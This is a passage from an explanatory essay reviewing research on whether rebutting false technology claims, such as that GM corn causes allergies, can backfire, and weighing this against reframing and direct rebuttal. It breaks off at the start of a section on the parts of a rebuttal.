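# Answering mistaken but emotionally persuasive claims about technology: rebuttal, backfire and reframing

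## What it means for a rebuttal to strengthen a claim

Some of the factual claims about new technologies that move people most are wrong, and both critics and promoters make them. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether answering a false claim makes belief in it fall, stay the same or rise. They call a rise the backfire effect. Speakers are often advised to change the question rather than refute false claims one by one, on the grounds that refuting them only makes them stronger. That advice depends on the backfire effect.

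When a parent at a public meeting says that genetically modified (GM) corn causes severe allergic reactions, a plant scientist on the panel can refute this with the results of allergy tests, talk instead about crops that might relieve hunger, or take the next question. Calabrese and Albarracín (2023) tested nearly the same choice in *Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it*. Their 360 participants read a short mock news article claiming that a new GM corn product had caused severe allergic reactions. Some then read a second article refuting the first, some read one on how GM crops could help feed the world, and the rest read nothing more. Calabrese and Albarracín call the use of the hunger article "bypassing", which means leaving the false claim unanswered and giving true information that points to the opposite conclusion.

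### When a claim counts as mistaken

The scientist should be sure that the parent is wrong before she refutes the claim, and the real history of the allergy claim is messier than the mock article. By 2000, StarLink corn, which carried an inserted protein called Cry9c, had accidentally entered the American food supply. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated the complaints that followed. According to the *Executive Summary* of its investigation, 28 people had suffered apparent allergic reactions and had also eaten corn products that may have contained the protein. A government laboratory tested their blood for an allergic response to Cry9c and found none. The investigators still did not rule out an allergy because, according to the CDC's *Summary and Recommendations*, food allergies can occur without detectable antibodies in the blood, and they had no sample from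 a person known to be allergic to Cry9c to check the test against.

So the claim that StarLink made those 28 people ill is unsupported, but it has not been shown to be false. The claim that the GM corn in shops causes severe allergic reactions is mistaken on the available evidence. WHO's *Food, genetically modified* (2014) reports no allergic effects from the GM foods then on the market, and the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that commercial GM crops carry different health risks from conventional ones. But it is true that genetic modification can put an allergen into a food. The University of Manchester's *Genetically modified foods and food allergy* describes a soya bean with an added Brazil-nut protein that caused reactions in skin tests on volunteers; regulators never approved it. The scientist would therefore be mistaken if she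 told the parent that GM food cannot cause allergies.

"Mistaken" here means wrong on a checkable matter of fact, whichever side is speaking. For example, the evidence is also weak for an enthusiast's claim that GM crops have made American yields grow faster. The National Academies committee compared soybean, cotton and maize yields before and after the crops were introduced and found no change in the rate of increase, though it did find that insect-resistant varieties reduced losses to pests. People are not mistaken in this sense merely because the other side rejects their forecasts or values. The claim that newer techniques will speed up yield growth is a forecast, which the committee considered feasible but uncertain. Whether shops should have to label GM food is partly a question of values, and the committee said that technical assessment could not settle it.

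Much of the research uses a broader definition. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) counts as misinformation anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading". Its example is a newspaper headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it invited readers to infer that the vaccine caused the death, for which there was no evidence. A rebuttal has to challenge that implication, which is harder than denying a statement.

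### Beliefs, attitudes and frames

In a rebuttal, or correction, someone states that a particular claim is false and gives reasons. Its direct target is a belief. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, define beliefs as probability judgements that link a thing to an attribute or outcome, as when the parent thinks it likely that GM corn causes allergies. An attitude is an evaluation of the thing as good or bad. The parent's dislike of GM food may rest on the allergy belief alone, or also on distrust of seed companies and a feeling that food should be natural. In the second case, the scientist could correct the allergy belief and leave the dislike almost unchanged.

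When somebody reports that a message "worked", it matters whether it changed beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs and considerably smaller ones on attitudes. The link between belief and behaviour is also weak. Lee and Albarracín cite a synthesis that found an average correlation of 0.17, which means that differences in belief account for about 3% of the differences in what people do. A changed belief can therefore be enough for a fact-checker, whose job is accuracy, but not for a health official who wants people to turn up for an injection.

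A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The parent has framed GM corn as a danger to health, and a scientist who talks about allergy tests, however well, is still talking about danger to health. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and 20 colleagues) favours rebuttal in general but acknowledges that any correction reinforces talking points that somebody else chose.

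A rebuttal might also strengthen a claim by repeating it. People tend to judge a statement truer when they have met it before, a robust finding known as the illusory truth effect. "GM corn does not cause allergic reactions" contains nearly all of "GM corn causes allergic reactions", so the denial might make the claim somewhat more familiar. This is only a reason to suspect that rebuttals backfire, because experiments on illusory truth repeat the statement without correcting it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, complain that writers often conflate the illusory truth effect with the backfire effect.

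They also distinguish backfire from two milder problems. The continued influence effect occurs when a claim keeps influencing people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that a restaurant gave a relative food poisoning, later learns that it did not, and still avoids the restaurant. Belief regression occurs when belief falls after a correction and then gradually rises again. In both cases the correction did some good. A backfire effect requires that the rebuttal leave people believing the claim more than if they had not received it.

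### Finding the right baseline

That last clause describes something nobody can observe directly, since the same person cannot both read a rebuttal and not read it. Researchers instead use a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to read different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so if their later answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the messages. Calabrese and Albarracín asked their readers how much they believed the allergy claim, on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured attitudes with separate questions about whether restrictions on making GM food were bad or good, unhelpful or helpful.

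In an invented example, people rate their belief in the allergy claim from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Those who have never seen the claim average 3. Those who read it average 6, and those who read it and then a rebuttal average 4.5.

Reading the claim raised average belief from 3 to 6, and the rebuttal brought it back down to 4.5. A campaigner who compared 4.5 with 3 might conclude that the rebuttal had made things worse, but the fair comparison is with people who read the claim and got no rebuttal, who average 6. The remaining 1.5 points between 3 and 4.5 are incomplete correction. Some researchers would call all of this continued influence, though a stricter definition also requires evidence that people accept the rebuttal and still reason from the claim. If the corrected group's average rose to 5.5 a month later, that would be belief regression, but not backfire as long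 as the uncorrected group stayed at 6.

The scores that would count as backfire depend on who received the rebuttal and on the comparison:

| Who receives the rebuttal | Baseline | What would count as backfire |
|---|---|---|
| People who have read the claim, compared with others who read it and got no rebuttal | 6 | An average above 6 |
| The same people, questioned before and after the rebuttal | Their own earlier average, here 6 | A rise above 6 that exceeds any rise among people questioned twice without a rebuttal |
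| People who meet the claim only through the rebuttal | 3 | An average above 3 |

The bottom row is the easiest to overlook, because a person who first hears of the allergy scare from the scientist's denial ends up at 3.5, lower than anyone else in the example who has heard the claim. The rebuttal has still backfired, since without it this person would never have heard the claim at all. Small effects of this kind could add up. Suppose 1,000 people have read the claim and 9,000 have not, and a widely broadcast rebuttal moves the 1,000 from 6 to 4.5 and the 9,000 from 3 to 3.2. Average belief rises overall from 3.30 to 3.33, even though the rebuttal lowered belief among the people it was written for. Swire-Thompson and colleagues raise the same concern about a broadcaster such as the BBC publicising a correction to something its audience never believed.

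Few experiments include every group needed to check all this. Calabrese and Albarracín did not include a group that hadn't read the claim until their third experiment, which used a different claim, that GM corn speeds up the growth of tumours. Of the people who read only unrelated articles, 59% already believed it. The figure was 76% among those who read the claim and 56% among those who read both the claim and a correction, which was statistically no different from the 59%. The correction completely undid the claim's effect, but without the added group it would have looked like a failure, because a majority still believed the false claim.

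Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested all four groups, using obscure claims that hardly anyone would have met before. Their fact-checks showed the claim with a red cross and the word "FALSE" but gave no reasons, so that familiarity would be as likely as possible to increase belief. A week later, average belief in the false claims on a 0 to 10 scale was 4.38 among people who had seen nothing, 4.81 among those who had seen only the claims, 3.86 among those who had seen claims and fact-checks, and 4.39 among those who had seen only the fact-checks. These scores show no backfire effect. But Ecker and colleagues also measured belief indirectly, by asking about statements that would be plausible if the claims were true, and found a small backfire effect: people who had seen only fact-checks scored 5.40, against 5.06 for those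 who had seen nothing. The effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with larger groups (4.99 against 5.01). The comparison was already a little weak because they recruited the group that saw nothing separately and did not assign people to it at random.

Accidents like this probably explain a fair number of reported backfires. Answers to a single survey question are noisy, and when Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed the published results, they found backfire in 37% of those that relied on one question and 8% of those that combined several. Noise is a particular problem when researchers question the same people twice. Someone whose real view is around 3 may tick 1 the first time and 3 the second, and if a rebuttal came in between, it will seem to have strengthened their belief. The remedy is to also question a group that sees no rebuttal twice, and to ask several questions each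 time, as *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did.

### Who is listening

An average also doesn't show which readers changed their minds. In the invented example, the 4.5 could come from four fifths of the readers at 3.75 and one fifth at 7.5. That last fifth might be people already committed against GM food, and perhaps the rebuttal hardened their view. To find out, we have to compare them with equally committed people who read no rebuttal. If those people average 8, the rebuttal slightly weakened the belief even in this group, and if they average 6.5, it backfired. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that reports of backfire driven by people's politics or identity have come almost entirely from subgroups like this, though news coverage and blogs often presented them as findings about everybody.

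The parent's question at the public meeting also has three audiences. The opponent has made the claim in public and may find it awkward to retreat. The opponent's committed supporters may hear an attack on the claim as an attack on themselves. Some of the undecided onlookers have heard about the allergies and some have not. Saying nothing protects onlookers who have never heard the rumour, but those who have heard it stay at 6. Changing the subject may interest onlookers who were never much worried about allergies, but the opponent can then tell everyone that the scientist dodged the question. Van der Linden and colleagues also point out that fact-checks often miss the people they are meant for, partly because those inclined to believe the claim avoid the correction. Most of the experiments resemble an onlooker reading alone, with no opponent to answer back, so their results apply more safely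 to onlookers than to the opponent or the opponent's supporters.

Three positions compete over what the scientist should do. The first is that she should not answer point by point, because a rebuttal makes the claim more familiar (familiarity backfire) or threatens the identity of those who hold it (worldview backfire). This position grew out of a few early experiments, on a flu-vaccine leaflet and on Iraq's weapons, that later researchers have had trouble repeating. Defenders of direct rebuttal hold that most people move towards the evidence when someone explains it to them, and that silence leaves the claim unchallenged. Advocates of reframing hold that people's overall judgement of the technology matters most, and that a speaker can shift it by raising other considerations. The first two positions contradict each other about how rebuttals affect belief. The third is mostly about attitudes,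 so a person could accept that rebuttals work as their defenders say and still advise the scientist to talk about hunger.

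## The case against answering point by point

A speaker who refutes a false claim could do harm in several unrelated ways. The plant scientist at the public meeting might make the allergy claim more familiar, provoke people who already dislike GM food, lose the audience in detail, keep everyone talking about allergies, or alarm people who had never heard the claim. The evidence for these dangers varies a lot in quality, and some would remain even if every rebuttal lowered belief in the claim, but advice against answering point by point tends to treat them as one problem.

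### Familiarity

The best-known evidence comes from an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccination that the CDC produced for doctors to give their patients. The flyer listed myths, such as the belief that the vaccine's side effects are worse than the flu, and countered them with facts. Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz gave some undergraduates this flyer, others a version containing only the facts, and a comparison group nothing. Some students answered questions straight away and others 30 minutes later. Most readers know the study from a few paragraphs in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, a 2007 book chapter that the three researchers wrote with Lawrence Sanna.

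Students who answered straight after reading the myths-and-facts flyer mistook 4% of the myths for facts and 3% of the facts for myths. Among those who answered half an hour later, the figures were 15% and 2%. The students who waited were more inclined to call any statement from the flyer true. If they had simply been forgetting what they read, both kinds of mistake should have been more common.

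The students' attitudes changed in a similar way. At first, those who read either flyer were more favourable to flu vaccination and more willing to get vaccinated than students who had read nothing. Half an hour later, this was still true of those who had read the facts-only flyer, but those who had read the myths-and-facts flyer now scored lower on both measures than students who had read nothing.

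Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to memories fading at different rates. A student who reads the flyer at first remembers both a statement about side effects and that the flyer called it false, but forgets the correction sooner. When the student meets the statement again, it feels familiar, and people treat familiarity as a sign that many others believe something. That is usually reasonable, since widely held beliefs do come up more often, but people are bad at keeping track of where they heard things. *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016) describes an experiment in which hearing an opinion three times from one person was almost as influential as hearing it from three different people.

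A related 2005 experiment by Skurnik, Yoon, Park and Schwarz suggested that repeating a correction could increase belief in the false claim. The researchers showed younger and older adults claims such as "Shark cartilage is good for your arthritis" and labelled each one true or false, either once or three times. Three days later, older adults mistook 29% of the false claims for true if they had seen the label once, and 40% if they had seen it three times. Younger adults did better after three labels than after one.

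None of these percentages establishes a backfire effect on belief. Schwarz and colleagues do not say how many of the flu myths the students without a flyer believed, and since these were common misconceptions, the figure could well have been above 15%. Ecker and colleagues point out that the shark cartilage experiment lacked a group that had never seen the claims. The drop in attitudes and intentions is better evidence because the researchers compared flyer readers with students who had read nothing, but the chapter gives neither the number of students nor the size of the drop. Ecker and colleagues call the flyer study the only clear demonstration of familiarity backfire, and later researchers have mostly failed to replicate the effect.

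It is also unclear whether familiarity caused the drop. Schwarz, Newman and Leach suggest that the flyer put students off the vaccine by showing them that there was some controversy about it. If so, it could also put off readers who remembered which statements were false, though it is hard to see why the effect would take half an hour to appear.

### Identity

A rebuttal might also provoke people for whom the claim is part of a larger commitment. The study usually cited for this, *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), is about the Iraq war. In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press report of a speech by President George W. Bush. Bush spoke of a real risk that Saddam Hussein would have passed weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students read a version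 that also described the Duelfer Report, in which a US government adviser concluded that Iraq had neither stockpiles of such weapons nor a programme to make them when the invasion began.

All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles immediately before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy the weapons before American forces arrived. Among conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 13% and 22%.

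Nyhan and Reifler think the conservatives silently argued against the correction. Someone who does this vigorously enough may end up with more reasons for the original belief in mind than they had at the start. Distrust of the media would not explain the result so easily, because readers who distrust a correction should ignore it and leave their belief unchanged.

The result depends on 33 conservatives divided between two groups, so a few different answers would have erased it. The statement was also an awkward test, because a conservative who accepted that nobody had found any weapons could still agree that Saddam Hussein must have hidden them. The correction may even have brought that explanation to mind.

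When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with 197 students in spring 2006, they changed the date and setting of the speech and cut the clause about hiding or destroying weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the simpler wording left less room for argument, that conservatives cared less about Iraq by then, or that they had followed the Bush administration as it moved to other justifications for the war. They also looked for a backfire effect among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Belief did increase in that group, but it included only eight people to the right of centre, and the increase was not statistically significant.

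The same students also read about two other claims. One was that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, which nearly all economists who had studied the question rejected. Among conservatives who read a correction with figures showing that revenue had fallen, 67% agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of conservatives who read no correction. The other claim, more attractive to liberals, was that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only restricted federal funding for it. That correction reduced belief in the claim among centrists and conservatives. It had no significant effect on liberals, but it did not backfire. Labeling the articles as from the *New York Times* or Fox News made no detectable difference.

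So corrections backfired in two of these four tests, both times among conservatives. Psychologists disagree about whether conservatives are more prone to this. *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) cites one group of researchers who link it to dogmatism and another who expect it on both sides whenever the facts are unwelcome. In one study it mentions, liberals given an unwelcome message about the merits of nuclear power reacted much as conservatives do. If the cause is identity, a technology's promoters should be as touchy as its critics. A parent who has bought organic food for years may take the allergy tests as an attack, and someone who has spent a career selling GM seed may react just as badly to the National Academies' figures on yields.

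### Volume

Even a rebuttal that nobody resents could fail if it contains too many arguments. Cook and Lewandowsky (2011) call this the overkill backfire effect in the first edition of *The Debunking Handbook*, a guide that later took a more favourable view of rebuttal. In an excerpt posted online that November, *The Debunking Handbook Part 3*, they reported that rebuttals with three arguments reduced the influence of misinformation more than rebuttals with twelve, which reinforced the myth.

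Their source, the chapter by Schwarz and colleagues, describes a different effect. In one experiment, students listed reasons why they might fail an exam that was 28 days away. Listing three reasons made them less confident of passing, but listing twelve did not. Twelve reasons are hard to think of, and the students apparently took this difficulty as a sign that they were unlikely to fail. Professional market analysts responded the same way when asked for two or twelve ways a company's plans might go wrong.

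People who listen to a rebuttal don't have to think of the arguments themselves, so they never have this experience of difficulty. The chapter mentions an experiment in which participants, like these listeners, only read a list of someone else's arguments. They found a long list more persuasive than a short one. On this evidence, the scientist should if anything give the parent more reasons. When Cook and Lewandowsky issued a second version of the handbook in January 2012, they changed the sentence to refer to "generating" three or twelve arguments. That was more accurate, but they still advised debunkers to use fewer arguments.

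A more modest version of the argument is that simple claims are easier to remember than complicated corrections. In *The Problem With Facts*, Harford (2017), a journalist who had checked facts for the BBC, uses an example from the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. The Leave campaign painted a bus with the false claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. *The Guardian* responded with an article that repeated the figure in its headline, then spent hundreds of words on the details, including the dictionary definition of "send". Harford suspects that ordinary voters would have concluded that politicians are untrustworthy but that Britain did seem to send the EU a lot of money. This is a plausible guess, but the essay includes no data on what readers concluded.

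Answering point by point also takes more effort than making the claims. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. His remark was more a joke than a measurement, but the StarLink affair fits it. Anyone can say in a few seconds that a corn product made people ill, and even a CDC investigation could not rule it out.

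In a live debate the difference can be decisive. Suppose an opponent needs ten seconds to make a claim and the scientist needs two minutes to refute it. The opponent can make twelve claims in two minutes, and the scientist would need 24 minutes to answer them all. If she gets only ten minutes, she can answer five. Even if each of those rebuttals works perfectly, the audience may assume that she had no answer to the other seven, and she will have said nothing about why anyone would want to grow the corn. The asymmetry is weaker in writing, because a fact-checker can reuse an answer whenever a popular claim comes up again.

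### Agenda

The linguist George Lakoff made the best-known case that negating a frame evokes it in *Don't Think of an Elephant!* (2004). People told not to think of an elephant have to think of one to understand the instruction, and Lakoff argues that political denials work the same way. When Richard Nixon told Americans that he was not a crook, they thought of him as a crook. Similarly, the phrase "tax relief" presents tax as an affliction, so a politician who opposes "tax relief" has already accepted that description. A plant scientist who insists that GM corn is not "Frankenfood" has the same problem. Lakoff did not oppose all rebuttals, and he later proposed a format for them, the "truth sandwich".

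Nyhan and Reifler gave journalists related advice in *Misinformation and Fact checking*, which lists negations and the repetition of false claims among the things likely to make misperceptions worse. But Lakoff's argument is about more than false beliefs. "Frankenfood" is not really a claim that a laboratory could test, and a listener could fully accept the scientist's denial and still think of GM corn mainly as something that might be dangerous.

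The £350 million claim shows how an opponent could exploit this. Andrew Lilico, who supported leaving the EU, told Harford during the campaign that he wished the bus had carried a more defensible figure, such as £240 million. He later decided that the false figure had been more effective because Remain campaigners could not resist correcting it. Each time they did, voters heard another discussion of how much money Britain sent to the EU, a subject on which even the correct answer helped Leave. Harford admits that he and other fact-checkers made the same mistake. Leave won, but we cannot tell from this whether Remain would have done better by ignoring the bus.

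Some propagandists act as though attention matters more than argument. Harford cites research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts on people the Chinese government pays to post comments online. These commenters try to change the subject and almost never debate the government's critics.

Philosophers have developed a more careful version of the agenda argument in their work on counterspeech. *Counterspeech* (Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson, 2023) defines the term as communication that tries to counteract the potential harm of other speech. Many liberals hold that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?* (Lepoutre, 2019) considers a difficulty with this view that the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan had raised about hate speech: some changes to a conversation are easier to make than to undo. Once the parent has mentioned allergies, everybody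 at the meeting has them in mind, and the scientist can't deny the connection with GM corn without mentioning them again. The idea still stands out in people's minds after the denial, and it can keep shaping what they notice and ask.

Lepoutre nevertheless defends counterspeech. He recommends a "positive" kind, in which the speaker affirms a true picture that is incompatible with the falsehood, without mentioning the falsehood. The scientist could say that people with food allergies can eat this corn as safely as any other corn. The hunger article in Calabrese and Albarracín's experiment also left the allergy claim unmentioned, but unlike the scientist's statement, it did not contradict the claim. Lepoutre's advice can be hard to follow, because the scientist avoids the accusation but still uses the word "allergies".

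Fraser (2023) replies to Lepoutre that salience does not adequately explain why hate speech and misinformation survive counterspeech, and that other explanations lead to importantly different practical advice. For example, if the audience ignores the scientist because it thinks seed companies pay her, she needs to address that suspicion, because a positive message will fare no better than a denial. In *Discursive optimism defended*, Lepoutre (2023) summarises the objection as the claim that positive counterspeech is not an adequate remedy if salience is not the reason counterspeech fails.

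### Publicity

A rebuttal can also spread a claim to people who would otherwise have missed it. *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), by the media scholar Whitney Phillips, makes this argument about news coverage, drawing on interviews with journalists who had reported on far-right trolls and extremists. Such groups often wanted coverage of any kind, and even a disapproving article could give them a far larger audience than they could reach alone. Phillips advised journalists to ask whether a story had passed a "tipping point", meaning that it had already spread beyond the group where it began.

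Schwarz, Newman and Leach describe a food scare that seems to have spread in this way. In 2000, a rumour went round the internet that imported bananas carried flesh-eating bacteria. The CDC set up a hotline to reassure people, and the *Los Angeles Times* ran an article explaining how the hoax had gained credibility. The article brought the rumour to the newspaper's readers, and some people later misremembered the CDC and the newspaper as its sources. Nobody seems to have counted how many people the hotline and the article reassured, so we can't judge from this case whether the CDC should have kept quiet.

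There is some experimental evidence that people make this kind of mistake about sources. Schwarz and colleagues report a study by Alison Fragale and Chip Heath, who showed people claims such as "the wax lining of instant-noodle cups caused cancer in rats." The more often people had seen a claim, the more likely they were to guess that it came from *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, rather than the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid.

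Whether publicity does more harm than good depends on how many people already know the claim. In the earlier invented example, a rebuttal lowered belief by 1.5 points among people who had read the claim and raised it by 0.2 points among people who had not. If a share *h* of the audience has read the claim, average belief changes by −1.5*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*), which is zero when *h* is about 0.12. With these numbers, the scientist should answer only if more than about 12% of her audience have read the claim. Phillips's tipping point is a rough version of the same calculation. Publicity is a reason for silence only if the rebuttal raises belief among people new to the claim.

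### How the arguments became general advice

The Iraq result reached the public quickly. In July 2010 the *Boston Globe* ran an essay discussing it under the headline "How facts backfire", as Nyhan noted in *Boston Globe article on correcting misperceptions*. The headline left out that the facts had backfired only on conservatives and had not backfired the second time.

Cook and Lewandowsky then turned the research into a handbook for debunkers. They warned that debunkers could reinforce a myth by making it familiar, by offering too many arguments or by threatening people's worldviews. They advised debunkers to avoid mentioning the myth if possible. Otherwise, debunkers should put the central fact in the headline, warn readers before stating the myth, and explain what was wrong with it or what had really happened. Cook and Lewandowsky also recommended concentrating on the undecided majority.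 People who cite the handbook as a reason never to rebut anything go further than it did, because it explained how to rebut myths carefully.

Cook and Lewandowsky made stronger claims than their evidence supported. They called the familiarity backfire effect "real" based on the flu flyer experiment, but cited the shark cartilage paper, which reports a different experiment. To illustrate worldview backfire, they described a study of Republicans who believed that Saddam Hussein had been involved in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Only 2% changed their minds when they saw evidence against it. This shows that most of them resisted correction, but not that the correction strengthened their belief.

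In *Debunking Advice Debunked* (PLOS Blogs, 2017), Hilda Bastian argued that the evidence had never been strong enough to support such recommendations. She said researchers had relied too heavily on their own results, and nobody had systematically gathered and assessed the rest. The advice stayed in circulation. When Lewandowsky and colleagues replaced the handbook in 2020 with an edition that largely withdrew the warnings about backfire, they noted that people were still downloading the old one a couple of thousand times in most months.

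Harford's essay brought the same research to a general audience and added the history of the tobacco industry, which kept the dangers of smoking in dispute for decades after scientists had established them. He gives three reasons why facts fail to persuade: a simple lie is easier to remember than a complicated truth, facts can be boring, and they can feel threatening. To support the second, he cites a study of 1.2 million internet users in which only about 4% read at least ten news articles and two opinion pieces in three months. Most people will therefore never see a careful fact-check. This is a good reason to doubt that fact-checks are enough, but a fact-check cannot make people more gullible if they never read it.

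Harford illustrates the threat with an experiment on parents by Nyhan, Reifler and others. Information debunking the supposed link between vaccines and autism reduced belief in the link, but parents who were already wary of vaccines became less willing to vaccinate. Reifler's explanation is that people accept the correction and then think of other reasons for their reluctance. Measuring only belief would therefore have made the rebuttal look like a success. Harford still considers fact-checking a valuable part of the answer, and he suggests making people curious about how the world works.

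### What would count as evidence

The familiarity, identity and overkill arguments all hold that a correction can backfire by strengthening belief in the claim, so an experiment that finds no rise in belief counts directly against them. The arguments about time, agenda and publicity are harder to settle. A correction could lower belief among everyone who had heard the claim and still take up the whole meeting, keep attention on allergies, or spread the claim to too many people who had not heard it.

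| Argument | What should happen if it is right | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Belief ends up higher after a rebuttal that repeats the claim, especially after a delay | People with the same earlier exposure to the claim who read no rebuttal |
| Identity | Belief rises among people whose politics or identity the claim supports | Equally committed people who read no rebuttal |
| Overkill | A rebuttal with many arguments leaves belief higher than having no rebuttal, while one with few arguments lowers it | Readers of the short rebuttal, and people who read none |
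| Cost | A speaker who answers every claim persuades fewer people overall | The same speaker using the time to make her own case |
| Agenda | Belief in the claim may fall, but its subject weighs more heavily in people's attitude to the technology | People who read a message on another subject |
| Publicity | Belief rises among people who first meet the claim in the rebuttal | People who have seen neither the claim nor the rebuttal |

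Timing should help distinguish the familiarity explanation from the identity explanation. If people forget the details of a rebuttal and remember only the claim, the rebuttal should work at first and fail later, as the flu flyer apparently did. If they argue with the rebuttal as they read it, their belief in the claim should rise at once, as it did among the conservatives in 2005.

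## The case for answering directly

Defenders of rebuttal argue that if repetition makes a claim seem truer, the plant scientist cannot prevent that by keeping quiet, because other people will go on repeating the allergy claim uncorrected. According to van der Linden and colleagues, belief in a repeated statement rises most over the first few exposures. A speaker who waits to see whether a rumour will fade may therefore stay silent during the period when it gains the most believers.

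Silence can also mislead onlookers about what others think. Lewandowsky and colleagues warn of a "spiral of silence", in which most people reject a claim but say nothing, leaving the subject to a vocal minority who believe it. They also note that people who see someone else corrected on social media can form more accurate views. The scientist's answer could therefore help the rest of the room even if the parent who raised the allergy claim ignores it.

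These reasons apply only to claims that people have heard or soon will. Lewandowsky and colleagues, like Phillips, would leave a little-known myth alone, though they advise debunkers to keep watching it and have an answer ready. They would also hold back a rebuttal when a speaker can still set the agenda with accurate information.

### Answering an opponent in public

In 2019, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt, measured the harm done when misleading claims go unanswered. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants, five about vaccination and one about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants learned about an invented disease called dysomeria and then heard or read a debate about the vaccine against it. A Mr Miller argued that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that was less than 100% safe.

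Schmid and Betsch randomly assigned participants to four versions of the debate. In one, no advocate of vaccination turned up, so Mr Miller had the last word. In another, the advocate replied with a "topic rebuttal", giving facts about the vaccine's safety, such as that official laboratories check every batch. In a third, he used a "technique rebuttal", which exposed the argument's misleading method. He called Mr Miller's demand an "impossible expectation", because no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin. In the fourth, he used both rebuttals.

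The debates generally left people less favourable to vaccination and less willing to get vaccinated than before, and the drop was largest when nobody replied. On both measures, people who heard a reply did better than people who heard none by about half a standard deviation, which means the average person who heard a reply did better than roughly 69% of those who did not.

Both kinds of reply worked. Topic rebuttal reduced the damage to attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and the damage to intentions by 0.33, while technique rebuttal reduced each by 0.31. Schmid and Betsch had expected the combination to work even better, as the World Health Organization assumed in its guidance, but its advantage over a single strategy was too small to distinguish from chance.

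Schmid and Betsch sort the usual arguments against vaccination into five topics and five techniques, which makes 25 combinations. A speaker preparing for a debate who needs only one kind of reply, to the topic or to the technique, can prepare five answers instead of 25. The techniques are fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, faulty logic and selective use of evidence. They appear in disputes about many subjects, so a speaker who learns to spot them can use the skill elsewhere. Supporters of a technology use them too. For example, an enthusiast who judges GM crops only by the fields with the best yields is selecting evidence.

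The replies helped most among the people a rebuttal might have provoked. Among participants with little confidence in vaccines, either kind of reply improved the change in intentions by 14 or 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 points among the more confident. Schmid and Betsch did not design the experiments to compare these groups, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is the opposite of what the identity argument implies.

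A reply still did not repair all the damage, and in five of the six experiments the debate usually did net harm even when the advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend that advocates refuse an invitation if refusing would lead the organisers to cancel the debate, and take part if it would go ahead anyway.

The experiments compared answering Mr Miller with staying away from the debate. The advocate never took part but ignored his argument and talked about something else, such as the suffering the disease causes, so the results do not show whether answering works better than changing the subject. The topic rebuttal was also closer to changing the subject than its name suggests, because it mostly gave evidence for the advocate's side and did not explain why Mr Miller was wrong. Schmid and Betsch also questioned people straight after the debate, and measured their attitudes and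 intentions, not whether they got vaccinated.

The participants were also onlookers rather than committed opponents. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports later experiments using the dysomeria debate and explains that the researchers avoided recruiting science deniers because such people are unlikely to change their minds.

The manner of a reply seems to matter less than its content. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that a hostile tone hardly changes how persuasive a rebuttal is on social media. Jokes may be riskier, since *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* warns that replying to a meme with another meme may be counter-productive.

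### Why a bare denial is not enough

A person who hears that several people ate GM corn and fell ill will usually connect the two events in a causal story, which psychologists call a mental model. In this story, the corn contained an allergen that made them ill. If the scientist says only that there was no allergen, she leaves the illness unexplained. A listener may accept her denial and still fall back on the allergen when asked what happened, because a complete story is easier to reason with than one with a gap.

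The remedy is for the scientist to say, if possible, what did make those people ill. Listeners can then replace the false explanation and still have a complete story. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that the replacement should explain as much as the false claim did and be no more complicated.

Offering another explanation in place of a mistaken one is often hard to do honestly. In the StarLink affair, the blood tests counted against the Cry9c protein but could not show what else had made the 28 people ill. A scientist discussing the case could point out that food allergies are common and millions of people eat corn, so some people will have a reaction after eating corn purely by coincidence. This explanation is less complete than one that names a specific cause, but naming a cause without evidence would replace one unsupported claim with another.

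Research on how people understand negation suggests another weakness of bare denials. On one account, someone who hears "the corn does not cause allergies" first forms the idea that it does and then adds a mental tag meaning "not". People may forget the tag before the idea, much as Schwarz and colleagues suppose happened with the flu flyer. A detailed explanation gives people something else to remember. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong, and that belief in the claim returns mainly because people forget the correction. One study they cite found some benefit up to two years later, but the effect usually fades, so they advise repeating corrections.

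### The parts of a rebuttal

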